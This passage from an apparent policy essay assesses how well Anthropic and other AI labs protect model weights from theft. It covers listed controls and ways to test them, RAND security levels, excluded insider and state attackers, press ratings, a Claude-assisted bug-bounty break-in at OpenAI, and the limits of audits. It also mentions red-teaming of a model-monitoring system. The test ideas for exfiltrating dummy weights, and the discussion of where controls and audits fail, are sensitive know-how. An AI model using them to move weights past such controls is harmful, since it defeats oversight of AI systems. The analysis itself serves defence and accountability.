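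| Hardware security keys | Authenticate actors | Look for any login that still accepts a typed code |
| Only approved company devices can log in | Identify and authenticate actors | Use valid credentials on a private laptop |
| No writing of weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Limit exposure | Copy a dummy weight file to an outside account under another name |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Authenticate actors | Start a download in the 59th minute and see whether it finishes |
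| Network segmentation | Separate entities | Try to reach the weight store from an office laptop |
| Central logging and anomaly detection | Detect intrusion, audit | Check that each of the other tests raised an alarm |
| Refusal of privileged requests from unapproved networks | Limit access | Replay a copied session token from outside |

Nine of the ten controls belong to the resist group. The tenth covers detection and the audit trail, and none is a reaction tactic, such as revoking access. Anthropic calls these its "notable" controls and says its program also includes responses to incidents, so it may have reaction tactics that it didn't list. The list also omits encryption, signed weight files, staff vetting and trusted execution environments, but Anthropic may use those too. Still, no listed control is aimed mainly at physical attacks, one of the six categories that the company says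 it plans for.

Counting controls also overstates how many obstacles an attacker faces, because one compromise can defeat several of them. An attacker who controls an engineer's approved laptop in the office defeats hardware keys, device approval, hourly logins and network checks all at once.

Some protections are described too vaguely for outsiders to assess. Anthropic gives no figure for the bandwidth limit, so nobody else can work out whether stealing the weights would take a day or a year. The February description of the approved-software rule covers employees' devices but doesn't mention the servers that hold the weights. When Anthropic introduced its first version of these protections in 2025, including bandwidth limits and two-person approval, it wrote that the implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

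According to the blog commentary, the August report attaches caveats to six of the ten controls but redacts the caveats and doesn't indicate which six controls have them. If every set of six were equally likely, there would be a 13% chance that a particular pair, such as the bandwidth limit and the second approval, had no caveats. A caveat could be trivial, such as an exception for an old test system, or it could exempt the machines that matter most. Redacting the caveats makes sense because a list of weak points would help a thief, but it means the public list shows only which tactics Anthropic has chosen, not how well it has implemented them.

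### The attackers that Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic applies these controls under its own tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which belongs to a different scale from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies.

In February, Anthropic put three groups out of scope: state programs that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and sophisticated insiders. According to the blog commentary, the August text again excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods, and acknowledges that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop them.

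The exclusion of insiders matters because RAND's third level, SL3, covers insiders as well as criminal gangs. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider so broadly that the term would probably include the engineer in the running scenario. So even if all ten controls worked perfectly, the company would be claiming somewhat less than SL3.

Anthropic expects the problem to grow. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and models that help attackers are improving faster than defenses. As Anthropic makes distillation and anonymous use harder, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive.

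thezvi objects that the company still takes only ASL-3 precautions although it now has Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The objection has force because Anthropic intends Model 2 for internal use only. A model that doesn't serve the public is the easiest kind to put behind a tight outbound limit.

### The ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels (SL-3). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

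Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen recommends cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access. Rosen accepts that these measures could slow model development, and wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise.

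Anthropic disputed how the article described the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because an outsider can't see whether the bandwidth limit works. But missing information could have made the rating too high or too low, since the assessors may have overlooked good protections as well as the problems behind the six redacted caveats. Reuters could not independently confirm the story.

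The disagreement matters less than it appears to, because it is only about whether Anthropic has reached SL3 or narrowly missed it. Nobody in the dispute claims the company has reached SL4, where protection against states begins, and Anthropic's own August report rules that out.

A break-in at OpenAI in September adds a little evidence. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into the company's systems with help from Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand ten experienced professionals for several months. However, RAND's levels measure how well a company protects its weights, and entering part of its network is only a step toward reaching them. The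 break-in is therefore better evidence of how much three people can now do with a good model than of how well OpenAI protects its weights.

### Whether anyone can keep out a determined state

Some critics think it is unrealistic to expect to protect weights while they are in use. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that weights can be no safer than the hosting company's computers. Anthropic promises protection from corporate spies, but cloud companies host its models, and a team of spies inside one of those companies would have physical access to the machines. The post concludes that Anthropic probably can't stop such a team and is therefore probably breaking its own policy.

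Whether Anthropic has promised to stop a cloud company's staff depends on how one classifies them. The promise covers corporate spies, but the February definition excludes insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights. Under either classification, the makers of server processors don't promise protection against someone who can open the machine, which could include a technician at the host recruited by a state.

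The hopeful view is that a company only has to make theft slow, expensive and likely to fail until the weights matter less. RAND's SL5 benchmark has eight independent layers of defense. If a state has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, it has a 0.4% chance of getting through all eight, and a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in five separate attempts. If the chance per layer is 80%, those figures rise to 17% and 60%. A 10% chance of one weakness that opens all eight layers, such as a corrupt security chief, would raise the 0.4% chance for a single attempt to about 10%.

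Nobody knows which of these numbers is closest, and the disagreement between the two camps is largely about them. The case for optimism is strongest for a model that a company runs only for its own staff, in its own buildings, behind a hardware limit on outgoing data. A thief would then need months of undisturbed access or a way to carry out a drive. The case is weakest for a popular public model in several partners' clouds, where the limit on outgoing data has to be loose and other companies hire the technicians. A company with both models could defensibly claim that the first model's weights are safe from states, but not the second's.

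Testing can't show whether the protections would stop the most capable attackers. A company could hire ten experienced attackers for several months with a budget of $1 million, which roughly matches RAND's definition of an SL3 attacker. It could also afford the $10 million budget of an SL4 attacker, but it couldn't lawfully give its testers a state's power to intercept communications or pressure suppliers. No test can imitate an SL5 attacker, so confidence in a design at that level can come only from argument, tests of its individual parts, and whatever intelligence agencies are willing to reveal.

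### What outside audits can show

According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3, 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

The most obvious benefit of an audit would be that the auditor could read the caveats on Anthropic's six controls, measure the bandwidth limit and publish a conclusion without revealing the weak points. That would also address the company's complaint about RAND's reviews.

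Reviewers' access varies widely in practice. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. For the February report, Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material, and METR still concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its case.

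Neither review was about weight security, but both suggest that outsiders can publish criticism even when the company has a veto. Both relied on reading a company's account of its controls, though, which can't reveal, as an inspection could, that a control is switched off. A METR employee came closer to an inspection in February and March by spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its models. According to the blog commentary, the employee found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had since fixed.

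Different kinds of audit can therefore find different failures. A common kind of business audit checks whether the controls a company has described worked over some period. It can catch a badly built tactic, but the auditor may never ask about the conversion server if the company didn't describe it. Finding a missing or badly chosen tactic requires someone to draw up their own list of attackers and copies of the weights.

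Auditors usually check a sample of records, which works better for finding honest mistakes than theft. If an auditor examines 60 of the year's 1,000 approvals for access to weights and finds nothing wrong, the error rate is probably below 5%. But a thief needs only one fraudulent approval, and the sample would have only a 6% chance of including it. For weights, the auditor should have software check every approval and devote human effort to attempted thefts.

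An auditor's findings are also worth stealing. If one firm audits several of the six companies, its files will describe the weak points of much of the industry. Each company can reduce this risk by keeping the detailed findings on its own machines and letting the auditor take away only the conclusions. Those conclusions should state which attackers the audit considered, when the tests took place and which parts were not tested.
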